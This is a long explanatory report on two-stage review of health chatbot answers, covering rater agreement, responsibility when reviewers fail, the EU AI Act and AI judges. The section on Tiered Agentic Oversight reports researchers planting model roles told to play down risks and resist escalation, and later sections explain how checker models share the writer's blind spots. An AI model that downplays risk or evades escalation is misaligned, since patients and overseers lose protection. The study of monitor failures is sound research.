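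Specific criteria don't guarantee agreement, however. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, refined 22 criteria for chatbots that talk to teenagers through 11 rounds with clinicians. Ten clinicians then rated 30 conversations, with three rating each one, and their agreement reached an alpha of only 0.55. They differed over whether a criterion applied at all, and over what counted as partly meeting one. They also couldn't agree on how much a chatbot should ask about dangers the teenager hasn't raised, since asking may reveal a hidden risk or create a new worry. These clinicians came from many specialties and kinds of practice, unlike the six at Spring Health.

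### Calibrating a nurse and a pharmacologist

Calibration means getting reviewers to use a scale in the same way. It usually begins with anchors, which describe what earns each level. Both mental health rubrics had anchors, but those in VERA-MH mostly named acts that a reader can find in the text. The top level for empathy in the psychiatrists' rubric required a reply to convey "deep understanding and compassion", which each reader has to judge for themselves. For the nurse, "tells the patient to stop, start or change a medicine" is a better anchor than "gives risky medication advice".

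Reviewers also need to know when an anchor applies. Afrasyab cut off part of each user's last message and had clinicians judge whether chatbots responded with suitable caution. One independent clinician approved 52% of the same 50 answers and another approved 70%. Afrasyab then checked the 33 messages behind those answers and found that 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help, for which caution about missing medical facts made little sense. Without a "does not apply" option, reviewers have to invent a rule for such cases, and their rules may differ.

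Next, the nurse and the pharmacologist separately judge practice cases with known answers, then compare verdicts and discuss the differences. Reese and colleagues set aside three examples for this purpose and rewrote the criteria on which raters disagreed before the real rating began. The method works best where a reference book can supply the answer, as it can for spironolactone and trimethoprim. No reference book can settle whether a reply to a grieving widow is too blunt, so in cases like that someone with authority has to choose an answer and write down the reason.

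After that, the two reviewers need to review some of the same answers. Neither a gate nor a funnel provides this, because the pharmacologist sees only one of the nurse's two piles, which leaves half of the two-by-two table empty. The organisation has to give both reviewers a shared batch and hide each one's verdicts from the other. A random batch of 300 would take the pharmacologist about two hours and 20 minutes, but at the worked example's rates it would contain only about three unsafe answers and two or three that both reviewers flag. They would learn more from a batch of half flagged and half passed answers, although the resulting kappa would measure their agreement on that batch, not on ordinary work.

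Standards also drift as reviewers get tired, get used to the chatbot's style or adjust to each other. Bentley and colleagues recalculated agreement after each set of 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. The running figure stayed nearly steady, going from 0.81 to 0.78 to 0.77, though nobody knows what would have happened without the feedback. Comparing reviewers with each other misses drift that they share. A nurse team can catch shared drift by slipping old practice cases back into the queue every few months. This also shows whether a nurse still agrees with her own earlier verdicts, which the psychiatrist study couldn't check because each psychiatrist scored each reply once.

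What to do about a disagreement depends on its cause. Tallam suggests correcting a reviewer who simply missed a date, but rewriting the rubric and rechecking earlier batches if the rubric itself left out the deadline. If the user's question lacked a vital fact, the chatbot should have asked for it. If reviewers split over competing priorities, the institution has to decide, because otherwise contractors would set its policy by majority vote. The dispute over whether every reply must say that it comes from an AI is a conflict of priorities, so arbitration can settle it for one reply, but reviewers will disagree again over the next.

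### Training a model on averaged ratings

Developers who train a model on reviewers' ratings usually need one number per answer, so they average the ratings or take a majority vote. These methods work well when reviewers share a standard and make random errors, which cancel out, but badly when reviewers hold different standards.

When the first psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and the third gives it a 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way. A program that learns to predict the averages therefore learns a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

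Averaging can also eliminate one reviewer's influence on how replies rank. The third psychiatrist gave 332 replies a score of 2, which lowers their averages equally and doesn't affect how they rank against each other. A model trained to produce better-ranked replies would follow the other two psychiatrists on those replies. It could learn the third's requirement, that replies explicitly say the user is talking to an AI, only from the remaining 28.

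If the developers save money by having each psychiatrist score a third of the replies, near-identical replies can get a 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another, and the program attributes the gap to the wording. With many replies assigned at random, these differences mostly average out. But if the strictest psychiatrist gets all the replies about psychosis, the program may learn that replies about psychosis are bad.

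Adding reviewers makes their average score more reliable but not more meaningful. The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.27 for one person's score and 0.53 for the average of three. If other psychiatrists varied as these three did, the average of nine would have an ICC above 0.75, which researchers call excellent. Developers would then have a precise estimate of the average opinion among such psychiatrists, but it might not match any individual's opinion.

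Jafari and colleagues didn't train a model, so it is unclear how much damage this does. Outsiders often can't tell whether a project has the problem. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by AI. Only 46% reported how much the raters agreed. About 30% described how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote or averaging. Those papers concern testing more than training, but the ratings have the same weaknesses in both uses.

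The spironolactone reply needs different treatment from the psychiatrists' dispute. If the nurse marks it safe and the pharmacologist marks it unsafe, an average wrongly records it as half safe. Only the pharmacologist knew about potassium, so the developers should use that rating. For missing emergency advice, which both can judge, they might reasonably use the more cautious rating. They can make these choices only if they keep each rating with the reviewer's role and reason. Jafari and colleagues go further and recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that strong disagreement on a topic lead to more human review of it.

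### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Five people who share a misunderstanding will agree almost perfectly, as Tallam points out. High agreement shows that reviewers apply a rubric the same way, but not whether the rubric is right.

Two of the mental health rubrics contradict each other on practical advice. Reese and colleagues mark down replies that give it to a user with psychosis, because nobody has shown that language models can give such users safe advice. The psychiatrists' rubric, which also covered hallucinations and delusions, gave its top score for actionability to a tailored, step-by-step plan. A reply that suggested a daily routine for coping with voices could fail under the first rubric and do well under the second. Finding out whether such advice helps or harms people with psychosis requires studies of patients, because kappa measures only agreement, and reviewers could agree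 completely under either rubric.

A checklist also hides problems it doesn't cover. If a rubric for the government chatbot includes only whether the stated facts are correct, every reviewer will pass the answer that leaves out the deadline, and the reports will show excellent accuracy and agreement. Before the rubric existed, one of the reviewers might have objected to the missing deadline.

Too much calibration can also defeat the purpose of having two reviewers. If the pharmacologist learned to flag exactly the answers that the nurse flags, their kappa would rise from 0.16 to 1, but the gate in the worked example would release 20 unsafe answers instead of 2, as it does under complete dependence. Real calibration wouldn't go that far, but Jafari and colleagues kept their session to 90 minutes partly because experts who talk for longer may start to conform to the group.

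The nurse and the pharmacologist are supposed to look for different things, so the organisation shouldn't try to maximise agreement between them. They do need to agree on how much harm makes an answer unsafe and whether an omission counts. Two nurses who share a queue need to agree on much more, because otherwise a patient's protection depends on which of them is on duty.

The form should also end by asking whether anything else in the reply is a worry, to catch problems its designers didn't foresee. If the pharmacologist's list covers only drugs, a reviewer has nowhere else to record that the advice to drink plenty of water is risky. Free-text answers are slow to read and can't be included in a kappa, but if several reviewers write the same complaint, that is good evidence that the checklist is missing an item.

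## Who is responsible when both reviewers approved

Suppose the nurse and the pharmacologist both pass the spironolactone reply, the organisation releases it, and two days later the woman is in hospital with an irregular heartbeat. The nurse says drug interactions are the pharmacologist's job. The pharmacologist says the reply was already marked safe and there were thousands more to read, so it got a quick check for completeness. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they mean nobody checked whether this woman could take both drugs. The lawyers in *Lacey* gave much the same explanation for their citations.

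UK business leaders disagree about who is responsible for a bad AI-informed decision. In a survey reported in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when each person counts on the others to act. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students alone in small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One voice, a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported the emergency before the voice cut off. That fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed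 four were.

The researchers suggested that witnesses share both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that a witness who can't see the others may assume one of them has already acted. This could also apply to a nurse and a pharmacologist who work through separate queues and never speak.

An extra witness helps the victim only if each person's chance of acting doesn't fall too far. If two people each have a 62% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.38², or 86%, about the same as for one person who feels solely responsible. For five people at 31% it is 84%. The four extra witnesses would have added nothing by the end of the seizure, and they made things worse early on. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone witness and none from a group of five. If reviewers behave the same way, two who rely on each other may catch no more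 errors than one who works alone.

The analogy is limited because the groups were small, with 13 to 26 students each, and nobody had given the students a job to do, whereas reviewers know that checking is their work. One result also goes against the idea that people leave a problem to the expert. All five students who believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward reported the seizure. But five people are too few to prove much, and anyone can fetch help, whereas a nurse who doesn't know about potassium has little choice but to rely on the pharmacologist.

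Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had made no difference to them. So an organisation can't learn whether its reviewers rely on each other just by asking them. It would have to compare how many errors each reviewer catches when they believe they are the only reader and when they believe there is another.

### The problem of many hands

Diffusion describes what people do before a failure. Afterward, investigators face what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly and knowingly, and he rejected the two usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone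 together.

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) recommends describing the outcome narrowly. No single person caused the woman's hospital stay, but someone approved a reply about two drugs without looking up whether they interact, and someone wrote nurses a list of dangers that left out drug combinations. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. Managers can be responsible without having foreseen that this nurse would approve this reply, because generalists miss interactions often enough that a competent manager would plan for it.

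Even so, the harm is often greater than any one person's share of the blame. The nurse followed her list, the pharmacologist was hurried, and the person who wrote the list may have left years ago. If Thompson is right, an inquiry into a failed two-stage review will blame "the process" and change nobody's job. He criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to assign individual blame. It reported that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, which anyone redesigning the agencies needed to know.

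To prevent future failures, Thompson argues that investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation's design, and that the organisation should then assign particular people to monitor and fix the design. He admits the irony of adding more people, but these people have precisely defined duties.

### Blame without control

Blame can also fall on one person who doesn't deserve most of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

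Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water in the reactor, so they inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish picked accidents that illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often it happens.

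Her more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road and bore some of the blame, but watching a machine that nearly always works makes that mistake likely. For two-stage review, the idea predicts that blame will fall on the pharmacologist, who handled the reply last, and not on whoever allowed 28 seconds for each answer.

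David Woods, an American researcher on how people work with automation, argued in the 1980s that a person can remain responsible for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to a machine. Suppose the software shows the pharmacologist the reply but not the woman's medicines, and releases it unless someone objects within a minute. The pharmacologist's name is on the reply, but the software has in effect made the decision. If Woods is right, adding a signature to such a system will change who gets blamed but not what reaches patients.

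### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act aims to give the people responsible for overseeing AI systems the authority to intervene. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

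Article 14 doesn't specify who is to blame if an overseer misses something. Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), places final responsibility on people at both the company that supplies the system and the one that uses it. But another passage says that responsibility for a prediction or decision is "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system", which an employer could cite to shift blame to its reviewers.

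Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is the Act's closest equivalent to two-stage review. It covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people answer the same question, so either one can prevent a false match from leading to an arrest.

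How much the rule protects people depends on what "separately" means, and the article doesn't define it. The Act's preamble, in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, one false match in 100 gets past both. With the high dependence that Swain and Guttmann assumed for routine checks, about one in 18 does. A loose reading of the rule could let the second person see that the operator has already clicked "confirmed", and the second check could then add little.

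The two-person requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could apply to a large share of cases.

A companion article on the European Commission's site requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. The minimum contents it lists for the logs don't include what those people looked at or how long they took.

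Lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026. They now take effect on December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to use the extra time to set up monitoring and documentation. A health chatbot that regulators treat as a medical device may come under the later date, while one that offers only general information may be subject to neither.

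### What a signature commits the signer to

Professional rules usually make the person who signs responsible. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. Relying on a colleague's check is a defence only if that reliance was reasonable.

The US rule on controlled drugs such as opioids is closer to two-stage review. The doctor is responsible for prescribing properly, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility" under the regulation. If the prescription has no legitimate medical purpose and the pharmacist knowingly fills it, both can face penalties. The pharmacist's responsibility doesn't reduce the doctor's. A chatbot company could adopt the same principle for the nurse and the pharmacologist, although the drug penalties are for knowing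 misconduct and most review failures are honest oversights.

Rules like these are based on the assumption that people read what they sign. Signing without reading takes much less work, as the American health insurer Cigna showed.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Insurers often have a nurse screen a claim before a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer can refuse to pay on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If the test or procedure wasn't on the list, the claim went to a medical director for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor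 said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

Company documents showed that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, or about 100 hours in total. At the 28 seconds the cataract surgeons spent on each chatbot draft, the denials would have taken about 2,300 hours.

One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A Cigna doctor signed a refusal to pay, saying the test wasn't medically necessary. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified.

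Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody lost care. It declined to answer detailed questions. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to turn down claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and pointed out that patients could appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% would appeal. Two members have since sued in California, alleging that Cigna broke the state's rule that claim reviews must be thorough, fair and objective, according to The Hospitalist.

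PXDX was a matching list, much simpler than a language model, and it determined who paid for care that patients had already received. Chatbot review has the same incentive, because a reviewer can approve a reply in a second instead of spending a minute assessing it, and the record looks the same either way.

California has since closed part of this gap. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Licensed doctors had signed Cigna's denials too, so the requirement to consider this information matters more than the licensing requirement. If the former employees described PXDX accurately, it would meet only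 the licensing requirement.

The law doesn't stop software from approving care, which makes sense because a wrong denial harms the patient more than a wrong approval. With a chatbot, a wrong approval is the error that harms the patient, so a comparable law would require a clinician's decision before release. It would probably also have to require records of what the clinician opened, since regulators can't otherwise tell whether the clinician considered the decision or just clicked a button.

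### Comparing the remedies

Organisations can respond to thinning responsibility in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Remedy | What it would change in the spironolactone case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner per case | The pharmacologist knows that releasing the reply is their decision alone | The owner signs without reading |
| Written duties for each stage | Someone has to look up the two drugs | A danger is on neither list |
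| A right to stop release | Either reviewer can hold the reply | Reviewers with quotas don't use it |
| Logs of who checked what | An auditor can see that nobody opened the list of medicines | Nobody reads the logs |

Naming an owner is the simplest remedy. It puts the reviewer in much the same position as the student who believed nobody else could hear the seizure. But Cigna's denials carried a doctor's name, so a name alone achieves little. In a funnel, the nurse is the only reviewer who could own the 9,425 replies that go out without a specialist reading them, and the nurse can't judge many of them. The manager who chose the funnel is a fairer owner for those.

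Written duties address the excuses that the nurse and the pharmacologist gave. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording each overseer's tasks, skills, authority and reporting lines. When they filled it in for an AI system that scores job interviews, they found that responsibility could diffuse between two formally appointed overseers. They tried the template only on cases they had written up themselves, so they showed that it can expose a gap on paper but not that it prevents harm.

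If each reviewer is responsible for only part of an answer, the second no longer catches what the first misses. Suppose that 60 of the 100 unsafe answers in the worked example contain dangers on the nurse's list and 40 contain dangers on the pharmacologist's. If each checks only their own list with their usual accuracy, the nurse misses 12 and the pharmacologist misses 4, so the gate releases 16 unsafe answers instead of 2. Overlapping duties are safer. The nurse could be responsible for her list and the pharmacologist for the whole answer, including anything on neither list, such as the advice to drink plenty of water.

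A right to stop release gives reviewers the authority that Woods found missing. For reviewers to be able to use it in practice, stopping a reply shouldn't count against their daily total. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Anyone who overrules a stop should also have to sign for it, which might have prevented the dispute at OpenAI over who decided.

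Of these remedies, only logs let an outsider check whether the others work. Cigna's scorecards let reporters count the denials, and nobody could have shown the 1.2 seconds without the company's records. Software can record how long a reply was open and whether the reviewer looked at the list of medicines, and this takes almost none of the reviewers' time. A log is better at proving that a review didn't happen than that it did, because people can leave a window open while they do something else.

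An organisation has to plant errors to find out whether reviews that look careful catch anything. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce wrong outputs during testing and training, such as an unsuitable insulin dose that a doctor should reject. It limits the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. Reviewers may be more alert when they know they are in a test, so the results will probably overstate how well they catch errors in live use.

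### Whether the named owner becomes a scapegoat

A company could pay one pharmacologist to sign off on thousands of replies at 28 seconds each, then blame that person when a patient dies. Gaube and colleagues also worry that organisations can shift responsibility for failures onto individual overseers. Reviewers who expect to be blamed will also have reason to hide mistakes the organisation needs to learn from.

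Leaving the name off wouldn't protect them, though. The operators at Three Mile Island got the blame because they were closest to the failure, whatever their formal duties. A pharmacologist who approved the spironolactone reply would be just as easy to find without the title of owner. A good log could help that pharmacologist by showing that the screen hid the woman's medicines or that the queue allowed 30 seconds for a decision that needed five minutes.

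Planted errors also provide a fairer test of individual fault by showing whether other competent reviewers would have caught the mistake with the same screen and time. In Biro and colleagues' inbox experiment, each faulty draft got past most of the doctors, so disciplining any one of them for missing it would make little sense. The case for individual blame is much stronger if nine pharmacologists in ten catch a planted interaction and the tenth was approving 50 replies every ten seconds.

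The law can also hold the employer responsible. In 1989, the US Supreme Court ruled that Rule 11 let courts penalise only the lawyer who had signed a filing, not the firm. A 1993 revision made firms jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances, and the special master in *Lacey* penalised the two law firms together. A firm that has to pay for its lawyers' mistakes has a reason to give them time to check.

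The objection is therefore a good reason to give any owner time, information and a right to stop, but a much weaker reason to have no owner at all. Thompson's argument seems to support appointing a second person to own the design of the review. In the spironolactone case, if the screen showed the two drugs and there was time to look them up, the pharmacologist would answer for approving the reply without doing so. The owner of the design would answer for a list of dangers that did not route drug combinations to the specialist, and would have to change it. That person needs power over staffing, software and deadlines. A junior "AI safety lead" who can only write reports would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

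## Using an AI model for one of the two stages

In the worked example, the nurse needs about 147 hours to read 10,000 answers. A second AI model can read them far faster and for much less money, so organisations increasingly give one of the two stages to a model. Cases still have to pass from one reviewer to the next, and a model passes on different information than a nurse would.

### Which handoff disappears

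In the simplest arrangement, a model screens every answer and people read what it flags, as in OpenAI's chain for violent conversations. The model replaces the nurse and hands flagged answers to the pharmacologist. A nurse can write that she has never seen two drugs used together, while a model usually sends a label or a score, sometimes with a written reason. Somebody in engineering chose the threshold for a flag. This is still a funnel, so the pharmacologist never sees the unsafe answers that the model did not flag.

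A person can also check first and have a model reread what the person passed, much as Google's system replaced the second reader of mammograms. This removes the handoff to the specialist but adds one from the model back to a person, who has to rule on the model's objections. If that person is the nurse, she can't assess a warning about potassium. She can accept every objection or overrule some that she doesn't understand, so the organisation still needs a pharmacologist for the disputes.

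In the third arrangement, several tiers of models pass cases upward to a person at the top. Every handoff is between models except the last, in which the person receives a case that several models have already discussed, along with their conclusions. Those conclusions could prime the person, much as the Sydney nurses primed each other.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of the third kind, called TAO, modeled on a hospital hierarchy. One model reads the case and picks the roles needed, such as nurse, general physician or cardiologist. Another assigns the roles to three tiers. A language model plays each role, with instructions to act as that kind of clinician, and reports a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and whether to escalate.

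A case moves up if any role in its tier recommends escalation, or if the tier agrees to escalate after discussion. The tier above can refuse the case and return it with comments. A final model then reads every opinion and discussion and writes the assessment. The system picks its roles at the start and adds none later, so a case can't be escalated to a pharmacist if the first model didn't choose one.

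The models in TAO can also escalate a case to a human clinician. Many of these escalations had high confidence scores, and those above 0.90 mostly concerned cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. A nurse more often escalates because she is unsure. Escalating with high confidence makes sense for grave cases, but it wouldn't help with the spironolactone reply if every model confidently rated it as low risk.

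The researchers tested TAO on five benchmarks, covering medical ethics, hostile prompts, health knowledge, triage dilemmas and misleading images, and report that it beat the strongest rival method on four. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, TAO scored 62.0% on the triage dilemmas, against 53.2% for the same model asked once. On health knowledge the scores were 92.0% and 90.8%, a difference within the margin of error. These benchmarks measure how safely the system answers, not how many of another chatbot's unsafe answers it stops. AI models graded the answers on at least two of the benchmarks.

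The tests that removed or changed parts of the system are more useful for designing a review. Removing the three first-tier roles reduced safety the most, and removing the single top-tier role reduced it the least. That is partly because the first tier had more roles and saw more cases, but a second test also suggested that the first tier matters more. Putting the most capable models in the first tier and weaker ones above them worked about as well as using the most capable models everywhere, while the reverse order did worse. Organisations usually have to put their less specialised human reviewers first because specialists are scarce. One that screens with a model has good reason to use its best model for the first reading instead of its cheapest.

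Kim, Jeong and colleagues also planted roles instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as they added more of these roles, though it stayed higher than in two rival systems.

In a side study with clinicians, doctors' feedback raised TAO's accuracy on triage scenarios from 40% to 60% without making correct assessments wrong. AMIE's diagnoses, by contrast, were usually right before review, and doctors' edits made them worse more often than better.

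### An AI judge that flags too much

An AI judge is a model that grades another model's output. A second study of clinical answers, Afrasyab's (2026) *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, as the judge. Four newer models answered medical questions, many of which lacked important facts. The judge marked an answer as unsafe if the answer gave a firm diagnosis or treatment without enough information and neither admitted doubt nor asked for what was missing.

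Three physicians then rated 120 of the answers without seeing the judge's flags. The judge had flagged 53 of them (44%), including all 8 (6.7%) that a majority of the physicians rated unsafe. Only 15% of its flags were correct.

Those 8 cases are too few to show that the judge catches every unsafe answer. Afrasyab therefore put together another 72 answers that were more likely to be unsafe, without looking at the judge's marks. The physicians could rate 66 of them, and a majority rated 6 unsafe. The judge caught all 6 and passed 55% of the safe answers, but with so few unsafe answers, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%.

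This table shows how much that uncertainty matters in the worked example. The judge replaces the nurse in the funnel, and the pharmacologist is as accurate as before.

| First reviewer | Answers the specialist reads | Specialist hours | Unsafe answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 575 | 4.5 | 28 |
| AI judge that catches 100% | 4,555 | 35 | 10 |
| AI judge that catches 61% | 4,516 | 35 | 45 |

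If the judge does catch every unsafe answer, using it saves the nurse's 147 hours and releases fewer unsafe answers, but takes about 31 more hours of the pharmacologist's time. If it catches 61%, patients receive more unsafe answers and the pharmacologist still has to read thousands of harmless ones. Even if the judge catches every unsafe answer, only about 1 in 46 flagged answers would be unsafe, so the pharmacologist would probably also become less attentive.

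The choice of AI judge can change the results substantially. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded 3,534 of the same answers with the same rubric. GPT-5.4-nano marked 1,147 answers as unsafe that Sonnet marked as safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Afrasyab was testing a prompt that told models to list missing evidence before answering. The prompt cut unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to GPT-5.4-nano's grades and by 13.1 points according to Sonnet's.

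To find out which judge was closer to the truth, Afrasyab gave the physicians a third batch of 90 answers, with extra cases on which the judges disagreed. One physician marked 87.8% of this batch as unsafe, compared with 5.8% of the first batch, and gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers. This physician reported no answers that broke off too early to judge, while the other two reported 17 and 19. Afrasyab excluded this physician's sheet because it had apparently been filled in from a template. The two remaining physicians sided with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge.

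If the excluded physician had been the only human check, the judge that flagged too much would have looked accurate. The problem showed up when the physician's ratings were compared with those of colleagues and with the physician's own earlier ratings. An organisation with a single human auditor will have neither comparison unless it plans for them.

### AI judges that approve too much

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. Clinicians made five versions of each of 40 rare cases, removing more of the clues each time. Language models diagnosed each version, and medical experts scored the results on seven qualities, including precision, reasoning and clarity. The researchers then had four AI judges grade the 142 results that the experts had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1, and gave the judges the rubric and the correct diagnosis.

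Even the best judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a passing score to 68 of the 142, or 47.9%. The worst, HuatuoGPT-o1, a model with special medical training, passed all 138 that it scored validly. The researchers attribute this to fluent writing, since a confident, orderly explanation can earn a high mark even when it leads to the wrong disease. Some answers may also have passed because the experts marked them down for something that the correct diagnosis doesn't settle, such as how well the answer weighed the alternatives.

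All four judges were small or old, so the 47.9% is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The set also contained only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Afrasyab's study and *CLExEval* used different models, rubrics and pass marks, and the only finding they share is that nobody can predict which way a judge will err. An organisation has to measure a judge's misses and false alarms on its own material before using it in either stage.

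### How well strong models find planted errors

Stronger models have become very good at finding some kinds of error. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, describes an experiment by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, based on the October 2026 medRxiv preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The journal *Science* also covered the preprint. The team gave 15 language models three clinical trial reports in which researchers had planted errors for a 2008 study, such as a flawed method of randomizing patients. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and even the weakest model found more than half. The 607 human reviewers in the 2008 study had found 27%.

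The models could have seen the old papers in training, so the team repeated the test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, and the best result was 99%. The average review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

The comparison with people partly favours the models. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the gap was somewhat unfair for this reason, since a model doesn't stop looking. The models also had current guidelines on running trials, some of which were not yet common practice in 2008. And clinical trials follow strict rules, so software can easily spot departures from them.

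Even so, these reasons are unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine planted errors, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none. People miss a lot when they check against a long list of requirements, while a model can go through the whole list every time.

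The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted any. Some of those faults may have been real, since the models were criticising published papers from leading medical journals, most often for conclusions that the results didn't support.

For chatbot review, the result suggests giving a strong model the checks that depend on a long list of known facts, such as which drugs interact. The model might well have caught the spironolactone reply, which the nurse could not. It would be less reliable for predicting whether this patient will understand the answer.

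### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Planted errors come from people, but a chatbot's own errors come from gaps in what it learned, and a checker from the same family of models may have the same gaps. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, warn that such a checker will approve these errors because neither model recognises them. The two models will then agree closely, and measures of agreement don't show whether this is because they share knowledge or because they share gaps.

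Suppose 30 of the 100 unsafe answers in the worked example come from gaps in knowledge that the whole model family shares. If a checker from that family finds 96% of planted errors, it would catch about 67 of the other 70 unsafe answers and few or none of these 30. Its real catch rate would be closer to 67% than to 96%, and a test with planted errors wouldn't reveal this unless it included errors of the same kind.

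The earlier calculations dealt with dependence between two reviewers, but here the same problem arises first between the author and the reviewer. TAO has this weakness too, because every role in its main comparison ran on the same model. Telling a model to act as a cardiologist may change its focus, but it doesn't add to what the model learned in training.

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of AI judges in healthcare, and only two tested whether a judge favoured text from its own model family. Thirty-six of the studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of those used no other family. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the rest typically had about three.

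Using a checker from another company probably helps, but models from different companies still raise the same criticisms more often than human reviewers do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human reviewers and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made of 82 papers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms and all three may have chosen the most conspicuous ones.

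The same study supports pairing a model with a person. The scientists rated 60.0% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had. But the models also made mistakes that the human reviewers didn't, such as misunderstanding the conventions of a narrow field or losing track of long documents. A second AI reviewer would add fewer new criticisms than a person would.

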